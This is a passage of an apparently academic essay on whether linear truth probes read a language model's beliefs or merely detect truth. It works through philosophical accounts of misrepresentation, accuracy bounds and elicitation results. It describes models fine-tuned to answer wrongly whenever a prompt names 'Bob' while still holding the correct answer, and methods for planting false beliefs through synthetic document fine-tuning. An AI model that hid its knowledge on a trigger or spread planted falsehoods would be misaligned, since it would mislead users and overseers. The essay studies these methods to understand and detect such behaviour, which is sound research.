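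This account supports the view that an accurate probe may be only a truth detector. In the nine-cue example, where a probe took a majority vote of nine weak signs of truth, each cue is like the spots on the face. It correlates with truth, but the model doesn't treat it as a sign of truth, so the model has made no mistake about the statement when the cue doesn't match the truth. Researchers give the cues a new function by training the probe, as the builder did with the metal strip. The combined verdict can then be right or wrong about the statement, but it comes from an instrument the researchers built.

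It is harder to say exactly when a state has misrepresented something. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to show that misrepresentation is possible. The forum discussion *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains that people who interpret neural networks face the same difficulty. Suppose a unit responds to horses and occasionally to a cow seen at night. It could be a horse detector that makes mistakes, or a detector of "horse or cow at night" that makes none. If we go by correlations alone, the second description will always fit better.

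A direction in a model's hidden states raises the same problem if values along it are high for both true statements and popular misconceptions. It may represent truth, with some errors, or it may correctly represent what people commonly say. One participant in the forum discussion suggests looking at what the observer goes on to predict. Someone who confidently expects the flashlight to show a horse, and then sees a cow, was wrong. For a language model, this would mean looking at how the later layers use the state. If the model draws conclusions from a misconception just as it does from facts it has right, that is a good reason to say the state represented the misconception as true.

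A state can also be wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, gives the example of colour. If objects do not have the colours we see, our experience misrepresents them consistently. She argues that theories like Dretske's, which tie what a state represents to what it tracks, have trouble allowing for this. Consistent errors are also the easiest for a probe trained on labelled statements to correct, because it can learn to reverse them. A probe could therefore score perfectly by reading a model state that is wrong about every statement.

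### Harding's test for misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these ideas into conditions that researchers can test with probes. She was writing about properties such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. On her account, a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** the hidden states carry information about the property.
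- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for a hidden state to misrepresent the property for some input.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and not as a strict definition, since philosophers disagree about the details.

A hidden state passes the information test if a probe can use it to predict the property on inputs the probe was not trained on. A truth probe's accuracy shows only that the hidden state passes this test. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers alter the hidden state to make probes' predictions of the property less certain, while leaving other properties unchanged, and check whether the model's output gets worse in the expected way.

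The test for misrepresentation starts from the model's failures. Harding's example is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", which the language model BERT, in her imagined case, wrongly judges to be ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To check, the researcher changes the hidden state h by some operation a, so that probes for the part of speech move closer to the correct label:

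D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

p is the correct label, written as a probability distribution that assigns probability 1 to "noun", and g is a probe. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Probes for all other properties should give nearly the same output as before. If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

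Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers read a hidden state, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. She requires the inequality to hold for every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble what the later layers do, and she usually takes these to be simple, linear probes. She distinguishes misrepresentation from the absence of representation. In misrepresentation, the states carry information about the property in general, but the later layers take this state to indicate the wrong label.

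Near-perfect probes cause a problem when this test is applied to truth. Suppose the stand-in is a probe that is always right, and the model gives a wrong answer about a statement. The probe already labels the statement correctly, so D is close to zero and the researcher has almost nothing to correct. The researcher would therefore find hardly any misrepresentation, however many mistakes the model makes. The model's state may be right about every statement, and the mistakes may all arise later. Or the probe may read the state differently from the model's later layers, which would make it a bad stand-in. A less accurate probe that resembled the later layers more closely would be more useful, because it would be wrong where the model is wrong.

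Harding introduced the condition to help explain failures. In her first version, she treated any failure as a misrepresentation if it was explained by what the model represents. In the revised paper, she called misrepresentation only one source of failure. The revision suits truth probes better, because a misplaced threshold can also produce wrong answers.

### An accuracy condition with a floor and no ceiling

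Herrmann and Levinstein keep close equivalents of Harding's information and use conditions and add two of their own. Beliefs should be coherent, meaning that a model that believes a statement disbelieves its negation, and uniform, meaning that the same decoding method works for statements about cities, numbers and people. All these conditions come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein drop Harding's misrepresentation condition as "redundant for our purposes", because a model that represents truth can always give some claim the wrong truth value, and researchers test for use partly by switching those values.

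In their illustration, researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was relying on that state, and the state can be wrong. Once researchers have shown that the model uses a state, they don't need to show separately that the state can misrepresent, but they do need to if all they know about a probe is its accuracy.

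Herrmann and Levinstein replace Harding's information criterion with accuracy, which requires the decoded beliefs to be reasonably accurate on questions where one expects the model to have true beliefs. They argue that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and that true beliefs explain success best. Like a probe's training data, the questions must have settled answers that the model should have learned.

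The condition therefore sets a minimum but no maximum, so a perfect truth detector passes it. Even the minimum applies only to a selected kind of question.

Herrmann and Levinstein connect the condition with the principle of charity, an idea from the philosophy of interpretation. Donald Davidson argued that we cannot begin to interpret someone without assuming that they are mostly a "believer of truths". Someone learning an unknown language would start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, rather than with monetary policy. Assuming that speakers are right about these links their words to the world but still allows them many false beliefs about harder subjects.

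In David Lewis's version of the principle, an interpreter should ascribe to a person even "those errors which we think we would have made" with the same evidence and training.

Training a probe on correct labels for every topic takes charity much further than either philosopher did. It selects the reading of the hidden states that makes the model right most often. An interpreter who chose translations this way would interpret each of the speaker's mistakes as a true statement, so they would never find out that the speaker was wrong about monetary policy.

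### Why accuracy and not reasonableness

Lewis's version resembles a condition that Herrmann and Levinstein considered and rejected. That condition requires a model's beliefs to be reasonable, meaning well supported by the model's evidence, rather than accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that it may be more attractive philosophically. Researchers control a model's training data and prompts, so they could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's demon deceives its victim, and its beliefs would then be reasonable but very inaccurate.

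They prefer accuracy for two practical reasons. First, truth is much easier to test than reasonableness, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. Second, a reasonable but false belief does little to explain why a model performs well. They make an exception for models trained on specially selected or synthetic data, whose beliefs might be entirely inaccurate.

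These are good reasons for anyone trying to find beliefs for the first time. But the questions that best satisfy the accuracy condition are also those on which belief and truth agree, so they cannot distinguish a probe that reads belief from one that detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein plan to identify true beliefs first and then extend the method to systematically false ones. This will work if the probe reads belief, but a probe that detects truth will return the facts on new topics too, and researchers may conclude that the model has no false beliefs there. Testing for uniformity would not expose the problem, since a good truth detector would also work across topics.

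Reasonableness is more useful at this later stage. Researchers need only some statements that the model has probably got wrong for reasons they understand, such as popular misconceptions, outdated facts, or falsehoods they have trained it to believe. They don't need a general theory of what a model ought to believe. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers might sometimes use such statements, though they expect this to be unusual for highly capable models. But these statements are the most informative ones for deciding whether a near-perfect probe reads beliefs.

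### A perfect record and the capacity to be wrong

A defender of the probe can reply that perfect accuracy is expected on easy facts. If a model has true beliefs about which animals are mammals, a probe that reads its beliefs should score 100% on that topic, and one that scored 80% would be reading them less well. The argument from false beliefs does not count against, for example, the probes that Bao and colleagues trained on statements about animals.

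This reply is strongest when the model's own answers are also right, but then there is no gap in accuracy to explain. When the answers are often wrong and the probe never is, the defender needs a reason to think that the wrong answers were not sincere mistakes. There is such a reason if the model says YES to everything, because its mistakes then don't depend on the content of any particular statement. A perfect probe on that model might be reading its beliefs. But if a model names the same wrong author however the question is phrased, the simplest explanation is that it has a false belief, and a probe that rejects that author probably isn't reading what the model believes.

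Another reply is that Dretske and Harding require only that error be possible. A fuel gauge that has never stuck could still stick tomorrow, and a person who has never been wrong about her birthday still has a belief about it. So the fact that a probe has never been wrong does not show that what it reads cannot be wrong and is therefore not a belief. The reply is correct, but it does not answer the numbered argument, which depends on the model actually having a false belief about something in the test set.

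A probe's accuracy on a particular set of statements can vary independently of whether the model state it reads can be wrong. A badly trained probe may make many errors in reading a state that is always right, and the forecaster has a perfect record even though the uncle's opinions are always wrong. Testing the probe on more true-or-false statements improves the estimate of its accuracy, but reveals little about whether the state can be wrong unless the model is mistaken about some of those statements. Researchers can investigate that by changing the state, or by misleading the model, and then observing what the model does.

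A probe may also avoid error because the test happens to contain nothing the model is wrong about. If a model has false beliefs about 2% of a large collection of statements, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them. Nonrandom selection can also exclude false beliefs. Gekhman and colleagues' knowledge-aware probing uses only questions the model answered correctly. This probably kept most false beliefs out of the training data, so the probe had little chance to learn the difference between what the model believes and what is true.

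Herrmann and Levinstein also mention testing probes on claims about which the model could not reasonably have a firm belief, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". A probe that reads beliefs well should give such a claim a probability near one half. Researchers don't know the answer about the stars, so to measure a probe's accuracy on claims of this kind, they could use the results of football matches played after the model's training ended. Neither the model nor the bare statement contains the result, so a probe that got these right would have to exploit some accident in how the researchers wrote or chose the statements.

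## How accurate a reader of beliefs should be

A probe that is never wrong cannot be reading the beliefs of a model that is sometimes mistaken. Most real probes are wrong fairly often, so to apply this argument to them we need to know how accurate the model's beliefs are. A probe that scores 90% on a set of statements is as accurate as a belief-reader should be if the model's beliefs about them are 90% accurate, but too accurate if those beliefs are only 75% accurate.

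### Four candidate ceilings

The lowest accuracy we might expect from a probe that reads a model's beliefs is that of the model's own answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard tests of factual knowledge mark each response right or wrong and treat all errors alike. Taking a score from such a test as the measure of what a model knows implies that the probe should never be more accurate than the answers.

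People who test models for dangerous abilities use a more generous standard, the model's accuracy under the best elicitation. Elicitation means bringing out an ability by any method that works, such as better prompts, more time to reason, or fine-tuning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the goal as the score a model would reach with as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in. It acknowledges that this work has no clear stopping point, because further improvement is always possible.

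Herrmann and Levinstein instead base their accuracy condition on the model's training. It sets a minimum accuracy for questions that the model should have learned to answer. It also suggests a maximum, since a probe that reads beliefs should not be reliably right about matters on which the model had no evidence.

Researchers who train a probe on correct labels and keep the most accurate version are aiming for 100% accuracy, the highest possible target. Hardly anyone would claim that a model's beliefs are that accurate.

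Calderon and colleagues measured something close to the first three on one set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded, or stored, if the model can usually supply it after reading the original text up to that point, typically about 100 words. They count it as recalled if the model usually answers four questions about it correctly. Two of these ask, for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask which band first played at that club. For the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, the results were:

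| Candidate ceiling | Nearest measurement | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | recalled without thinking first | 66–74% |
| Best elicitation | recalled with thinking | 88–89% |
| What training put it in a position to know | encoded | 95–98% |
| Perfection | | 100% |

A probe that was right about 85% of these facts would be 11 to 19 points more accurate than the models' direct answers, but no more accurate than the same models when they think before answering. The accuracy of the direct answers is therefore too low an upper limit for a probe that reads beliefs.

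The encoding figure needs more care because a model gets credit for encoding a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but for recalling it only if it succeeds at all four questions. A model that succeeded 90% of the time on each task and question, independently, would seem to encode 99% of the facts but recall only 66%. Real successes are correlated, so the distortion is smaller. It does not affect the gap between recall with and without thinking, because both are measured with the same questions. More importantly, a model that can finish a familiar passage has stored the fact in some form but does not necessarily believe it. The information a model got from training sets at best an upper limit on what it believes, and the model may fail to draw the right conclusion from that information.

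### How far elicitation raises accuracy

Wen, Ankner and colleagues found much larger gaps in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained only to predict text, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model had to judge whether proposed answers were correct. With a carefully written prompt but no examples, its accuracy on this and two other benchmarks was often no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on correct labels, its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 92.0%.

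Correct labels can teach a model as well as elicit what it knows. Wen and colleagues therefore had the model produce its own labels. They start with a handful of examples labelled at random, then add statements one at a time, letting the model predict each label from all the others. The search favours sets of labels that score highly on

U = α · Σ log p(label | statement, all other labels) − number of contradictions

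where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest, as it would be if all of them expressed one idea the model already has. A contradiction occurs, for instance, when the set marks two different answers to one sum as true. Fine-tuned on these labels, the model reached 90.9%, only about a point below the result with correct labels.

Two further experiments suggest that the labels reflect the model's own judgements. Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels with the same accuracy but with errors placed at random, and these worked worse as examples. The model's own mistakes had a pattern that was easier for it to follow, as one would expect of false beliefs. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connected quality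 with the sun. The researchers can't rule out that Llama had seen the benchmarks during training, which would make the elicited accuracy on them unusually high.

A probe trained with CCS, which uses no truth labels, reached only 63.0% on the same benchmark, even with the best layer and the better of its two readings. The model's elicited answers were almost 28 points more accurate. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that several other methods without labels, including debate, have also matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

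Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such results are too optimistic. The usual datasets have no feature that stands out more than truth, have balanced training data, and contain only questions the model can answer definitely. They built datasets that lacked each of these advantages, and no technique they tried performed reliably well on any of them. A high elicited score on a convenient benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how much elicitation would recover elsewhere.

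Letting a model reason before it answers raises accuracy even on questions that need no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with and without written reasoning. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to produce a right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. The researchers also replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain.

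The filler contains no facts, so the model must have had the information already and needed more computation to reach it. Real reasoning helped more than filler, mainly because the model recalled related facts before answering. When the researchers gave the model a short list of those facts and turned reasoning off, it kept most of the gain.

Elicited accuracy is hard to treat as belief accuracy because it can be too high or too low. A probe usually reads the hidden state right after a bare statement, before any thinking. If the model reaches its verdict only during the extra computation, it may not have had that belief when the probe took its reading, and the elicited score is then too high a ceiling for the probe. But elicitation can also miss beliefs that a better method would bring out, in which case the ceiling is too low. Moving a misplaced threshold also counts as elicitation, and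 Villuri and colleagues raised their smallest model's accuracy by 31 points by changing that one number. Elicited accuracy is still a better estimate than the accuracy of plain answers, because a researcher who skips these steps will mistake errors caused by a badly asked question for a gap between what the model believes and what it says.

### A bound on fidelity

Suppose the probe and the model's beliefs each give a yes or no to every statement in a set. Let A be the probe's accuracy, b the model's belief accuracy, and x the share of statements on which both are right. Then both are wrong on a share 1 − A − b + x. With only two possible verdicts, the probe and the belief agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so

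fidelity = x + (1 − A − b + x) = 1 − A − b + 2x

Since x cannot exceed the smaller of A and b,

fidelity ≤ 1 − |A − b|

This bound follows from counting alone and does not come from any of the works cited. If a model's beliefs are 80% accurate and the probe scores 95%, fidelity is at most 85%, so on at least 15% of the statements the probe outputs something the model does not believe. Fidelity reaches 85% only if the probe is right on every statement where the model's belief is right. If the probe's errors were independent of the model's, fidelity would be 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%.

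The bound can show that a probe doesn't read beliefs well, but not that it does. A probe and a model that are both 80% accurate could agree on every statement, or on only 60% of them if they are never wrong about the same statement.

A belief-reader that makes occasional random mistakes should in fact score slightly below the model's beliefs. If it misreads a share r of them, its expected accuracy is

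A = b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r = b − r(2b − 1)

If 80% of the model's beliefs are true and the probe misreads 5% of true and false beliefs alike, its expected accuracy is 77%. Misreadings cause more errors than they correct because more of the beliefs are true than false.

Nobody observes b, the accuracy of the model's beliefs, and the accuracy of its answers sets no upper or lower limit on it. A model could know every answer and lie each time, or it could believe many falsehoods but have learned which replies examiners mark as correct. To limit b, we need an estimate of how often the model says what it believes. If it does so on 90% of statements, b is within 10 points of the answers' accuracy, because answers and beliefs differ on only 10% of statements. If the answers are 70% accurate, the beliefs are between 60% and 80% accurate. A probe that is 95% accurate would then have a fidelity of at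 most 85%, meaning it matches the beliefs on at most 85% of statements.

A probe can be too inaccurate to be reading a model's beliefs, as well as too accurate. Elicitation can give a rough estimate of how accurate those beliefs are. If Llama's elicited accuracy of 90.9% on TruthfulQA is close to the accuracy of its beliefs, the CCS probe, which is 63.0% accurate, has a fidelity of at most about 72%, meaning it matches those beliefs on no more than about 72% of questions.

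### How often the model would have to contradict itself

In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, the probe is right on 850 and the model's answers are right on 700. If the probe reads beliefs exactly, the model has 850 true beliefs and 150 false ones. Its answers contradict 230 of the true beliefs (27%) and 80 of the false ones (53%).

The simplest story about a model that fails to say what it believes is that it slips at random, at the same rate e whether the belief is true or false. To get 700 right answers,

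850(1 − e) + 150e = 700

which gives e = 150/700, or about 21%. But slips at that rate would produce only 214 disagreements, about 182 on true beliefs and 32 on false ones. The example has 310. A uniform slip rate explains both accuracies and still gets the overlap badly wrong.

If the probe reads beliefs exactly, the model's answers must contradict its false beliefs at about twice the rate they contradict its true ones. This could happen if its false beliefs were weak. Suppose the model always states its firm beliefs and answers at random where its belief is weak, so that its answers reverse half the weak beliefs. The 230 reversals of true beliefs would then come from about 460 weak true beliefs, and the 80 reversals of false beliefs from about 160 weak false ones. The model has only 150 false beliefs, so, allowing for chance, all of them would have to be weak. That is possible but would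 be odd, because models repeat some wrong answers consistently, as Orgad and colleagues found.

Training to please could explain the 80, if the model gave the accepted answer instead of its own mistaken belief. It could explain the 230 only if the accepted answers to those questions were mostly wrong. A simpler explanation is that the probe and the answers are two imperfect judgements of the same statements, so each gets some right that the other misses. This doesn't require the model to tend to contradict its own beliefs when they are mistaken.

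In the logic task that Villuri and colleagues ran, the 4-billion-parameter model was right on 1,118 of 1,200 trials and the probe on about 1,140. If the probe read beliefs exactly, the model contradicted 52 of its true beliefs, under 5%, and about 30 of its 60 false ones. If the model had contradicted true and false beliefs at the same rate, that rate would have been about 2%, and its answers would have disagreed with the probe on about 24 trials instead of about 82. A researcher who looked only at the two accuracies would see nothing strange, because they are close.

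### Degrees of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein allow for models that have credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. If a model has credences, the highest accuracy we should expect from a probe that reads its beliefs is lower still, because someone who is 60% sure will often be wrong even when their opinions are reasonable.

Take a model whose credence in the more likely answer is 0.9 for half the statements and 0.6 for the other half, and suppose it is calibrated, so that those answers are right 90% and 60% of the time. A reader that has only the credence can do no better than pick the more likely answer. Its expected accuracy is

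(0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 75%

The Brier score measures the quality of the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. A calibrated credence c has an expected score of

c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c)

which is 0.09 for a credence of 0.9 and 0.24 for 0.6. The average is 0.165. A reader that reported some other number q in place of c would expect to add (q − c)² to the score, so it can't improve on 0.165 by adjusting what it reads. If it rounded every credence to 0 or 1, its accuracy would still be 75%, but its Brier score would be 0.25, the same as for answering 0.5 to everything.

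A probe that reached 85% accuracy on this model, over a large test set, would therefore be using something besides the credences. This conclusion assumes that the model is well calibrated. If the model were underconfident, and its 60% answers were right 80% of the time, a reader that picked the more likely answer would reach 85% using the credences alone. Before calling a probe too accurate, we need to know how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and here again the only evidence comes from its answers.

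The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their actual credence. Economists use such rules to pay people for honest forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein note that payment does not work with a language model, which cannot receive the money and may not want it.

CCS does not reward a probe for matching the model's credences either. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a probe that assigns 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation. Changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 would cut its loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, whatever the model's credences are. At best, a CCS probe shows which of the two the model considers more likely.

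### Statements the model cannot know

No model could know whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. On a set of such claims, half true and half false, a probe that reads beliefs should be right half the time. Researchers can set this ceiling without guessing what the model has learned. If they use 200 such claims whose answers can be checked later, chance alone gives an accuracy between 43% and 57% in about 95 of 100 tests, so a probe that scores well above that range is using something other than belief.

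Including unknowable statements in a test also lowers the score a belief-reader should get. If a fifth of the statements are unknowable and the model's beliefs about the rest are 90% accurate, a belief-reader should score about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. A probe that scored 95% would have to be right on at least three-quarters of the unknowable statements, even if it were perfect on the others.

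A probe's scores can be informative even when nobody can check the answer, as with whether the number of stars is even or odd. If the probe gives 0.9 to both, its scores can't be coherent degrees of belief. If it gives 0.9 to "even" and 0.1 to "odd", the scores are coherent, but either the model holds an unreasonable belief or the probe has picked up something else. The expected score of 0.5 for each is only weak evidence in the probe's favour because, as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out, it may mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't tell true from false at that point.

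*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," to ordinary true and false ones. A probe trained only on true and false statements has to classify such a sentence as one or the other, and some do so confidently. The study trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither, and tested it on 16 open models. It found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from the other two. A two-way probe therefore discards a distinction that the models make, and its labels for these statements may correspond to no belief at all. Arguably, though, "false" is a sensible view of a claim about a city that doesn't exist, which makes invented names a less clean test than the stars.

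The same study uses "The city of Bissau is in Congo" to illustrate a more common problem. Anyone with a map can label the sentence false, but researchers who don't know the training data can't tell whether the model ever learned where Bissau is. A probe trained on such labels learns to match the researchers' judgments, even about statements on which the model may have no belief.

Labels can also be wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann found the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch" in the science statements that Azaria and Mitchell had used. This is a common mistake, since people also sense balance and temperature. Suppose 30 labels in a set of 1,000 repeat popular mistakes like this one. A perfect truth detector would score 97%. A probe that tracked common opinion would agree with all 30 labels, and if opinion differed from the labels on only ten other statements,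 it would score 99%. Researchers choosing by accuracy would then pick the opinion probe over the truth detector.

If the model shares the mistakes in the labels, its beliefs also look more accurate than they are. The bound on fidelity still holds if researchers score the probe and the beliefs against the same flawed labels, because it depends only on where the probe and the beliefs agree. If they score only the beliefs against cleaner labels for the same statements, a 3% error rate in the flawed labels can shift the measured gap by up to three points in either direction, which is more than the whole surplus in some of the experiments described above.

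## Experiments on whether the probe follows the model

Experimenters can't directly measure how accurate a model's beliefs are, but they can sometimes change what a model believes, or only what it says, and see how a probe responds. If they get a model to believe a falsehood, a probe that reads beliefs should start labelling that falsehood true, while a probe that detects truth should still label it false. If they train the model only to say false things, neither probe's labels should change. Experimenters can also alter a hidden state along the direction a probe reads and check whether the model behaves differently.

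### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) gave models a known reason to answer wrongly. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve yes-or-no datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. In training, prompts that mentioned Alice came with correct answers, and prompts that mentioned Bob came with answers that followed a faulty rule. Under Bob's rule, the only correct answer to a sum is the true total with its first digit raised by one, as in 37 + 15 = 62, and the capital of a region is its most populous city.

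The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either one. In Bob's prompts the two often differ, so the test shows which one the probe learned.

Probes on the middle layers mostly kept giving the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues express this as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

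gap recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe still recovered 75% of the gap. Its AUC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

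In later layers, the probes sometimes switched to Bob's answers, probably because the model was by then preparing its output. From Alice's prompts alone, a researcher could not tell whether a probe at a given layer was reading the correct answer or the coming output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as it did at its best layer.

This is the clearest demonstration that a probe's extra accuracy can come from knowledge the model does not express. The model gives wrong answers for Bob while the probe gives right ones, and the same model answers correctly when the prompt names Alice. But the researchers created this gap deliberately, so the experiment shows that a model can have hidden knowledge and that a probe can find it, not that a probe's extra accuracy on an ordinary model has the same cause.

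It is also unclear whether the model's answers are false. In some prompts, for instance, the question is "Does Bob think that" a certain city is the capital of a region. A model that has learned Bob's rule and answers yes is correct.

In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts did not follow the model's output when the researchers moved them to Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues take this and the main result as evidence that the hidden states represent knowledge regardless of which character the prompt names. But if the states carry Bob's verdict as well as the correct one, a verdict can persist across prompts without being what the model believes. The researchers picked out the correct verdict by choosing the labels.

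Finally, the design does not give the models false beliefs, so the probe should give the correct answer in Bob's prompts whether it detects truth or reads beliefs. Researchers need a model with false beliefs to tell these two possibilities apart.

### Planted false beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make such a model. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The claims ranged from the plausible to the absurd:

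| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

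They compared three methods of planting a claim. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20. The second, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights so that the model links a subject to a new fact. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents from a world in which the claim is true, and the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

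They tested whether the model acted on the claim as well as repeating it. For example, when the planted claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. They also put the model under pressure, in one test by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed, and in another by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

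Models given the claim only in a prompt used it in their tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents used it and mostly defended it. Weight editing did badly throughout. Blatant falsehoods were hard to plant firmly, even by training on documents. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

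The probe results largely followed the same pattern. Linear probes showed that the model represented a plausible falsehood planted by documents much as it represented genuine knowledge. It represented a claim differently from genuine knowledge when only a prompt had introduced the claim, or when the claim contradicted basic facts about the world.

To the extent that a truth probe scores planted falsehoods as true, it is not a truth detector. On a test set made up entirely of planted falsehoods that the model believes, the model's beliefs are all wrong. The probe's fidelity, its rate of agreement with those beliefs, is therefore 1 − A, where A is the probe's accuracy. A perfect belief-reader would score 0% on this set and a perfect truth detector 100%, so a low score is evidence that the probe reads the model's beliefs. Few other tests separate belief-readers from truth detectors so widely.

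If a probe instead labelled the planted claims false, it might be detecting truth whatever the model believes, or the planting might have taught the model only to repeat the claims. The behavioural tests are needed to choose between these explanations. The second is more plausible for the prompted models, which abandoned the claims under pressure, and the probe's result then supports the view that models can hold knowledge they do not express.

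This test is weaker evidence against the view that the probe makes the judgement itself. Training on thousands of documents about Roman concrete and methane would persuade the model of the claim, but it would also strengthen the association between concrete and methane. A probe that detects whether two things belong together might then label the claim true even if the model had no verdict for it to read. A useful control would be to train on equally many documents that mention the claim and reject it. These would also strengthen the association, but a model that understood them would not believe the claim.

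If document training had produced only an association, it would be harder to explain why the training also changed the model's code, budgets and arguments. The agreement between those behaviours and the probes supports the belief-reading view more than the probe results alone would. The threshold account makes no particular prediction here, since a general tendency to say YES does not depend on which claims the researchers planted.

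Training a probe on planted claims labelled false can invalidate the test. Slocum and colleagues found that the hidden states for blatant falsehoods contain signatures that distinguish them from genuine knowledge, and the probe could learn to use these signatures. It would then be more accurate, but less faithful to the model's beliefs wherever the model did believe a planted claim. To test whether a probe reads beliefs, researchers need to train it on ordinary statements and use the planted claims only for testing.

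The researchers also need to test the model before they plant the falsehood. The unmodified Llama often already favoured the false version of events that happened after its training data ended. Slocum and colleagues explain that they chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false version, in which the event never happened, seemed more likely. In these cases, a probe that scores the falsehood as true after planting may also have done so before.

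### How context moves the probe

Planting changes what a model has learned, but a sentence earlier in the prompt can also change what it should conclude. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes follow such changes in Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and in OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. In one dataset, the prompt gives a school science question, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. It then says that certain premises are correct, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and ends by calling one answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared the probe's reading of the answer with and without the premises.

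In the results below for the smaller Llama model, "supported" means that the premises support the answer, and "contradicted" means that they count against it.

| Reading | Accuracy | No premises | Supported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice of "correct" or "incorrect" | 80% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Logistic regression trained without premises | 93% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
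| Logistic regression trained with premises | 96% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The probes' outputs moved in the same direction as the model's own answer. This was true even of the probe trained without premises, which suggests that it reads something the model updates as it processes the text.

But irrelevant text also changed the readings. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters and divided the resulting change by the change the real premises had caused. For the probe trained without premises, the ratio averaged 1.04, so random characters changed a typical reading about as much as a relevant premise did. For the probe trained with premises, it averaged 0.52. Unrelated but meaningful premises gave ratios of 0.90 and 0.58, respectively.

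The model's own answers had ratios of 0.96 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, about the same as the first probe's, so these results don't show that the probes read beliefs badly. If gibberish disturbs the model's judgement, a probe that reads its beliefs should be disturbed too. Stability is useful for detecting truth, but a steadier probe may have learned to ignore something that affects the model.

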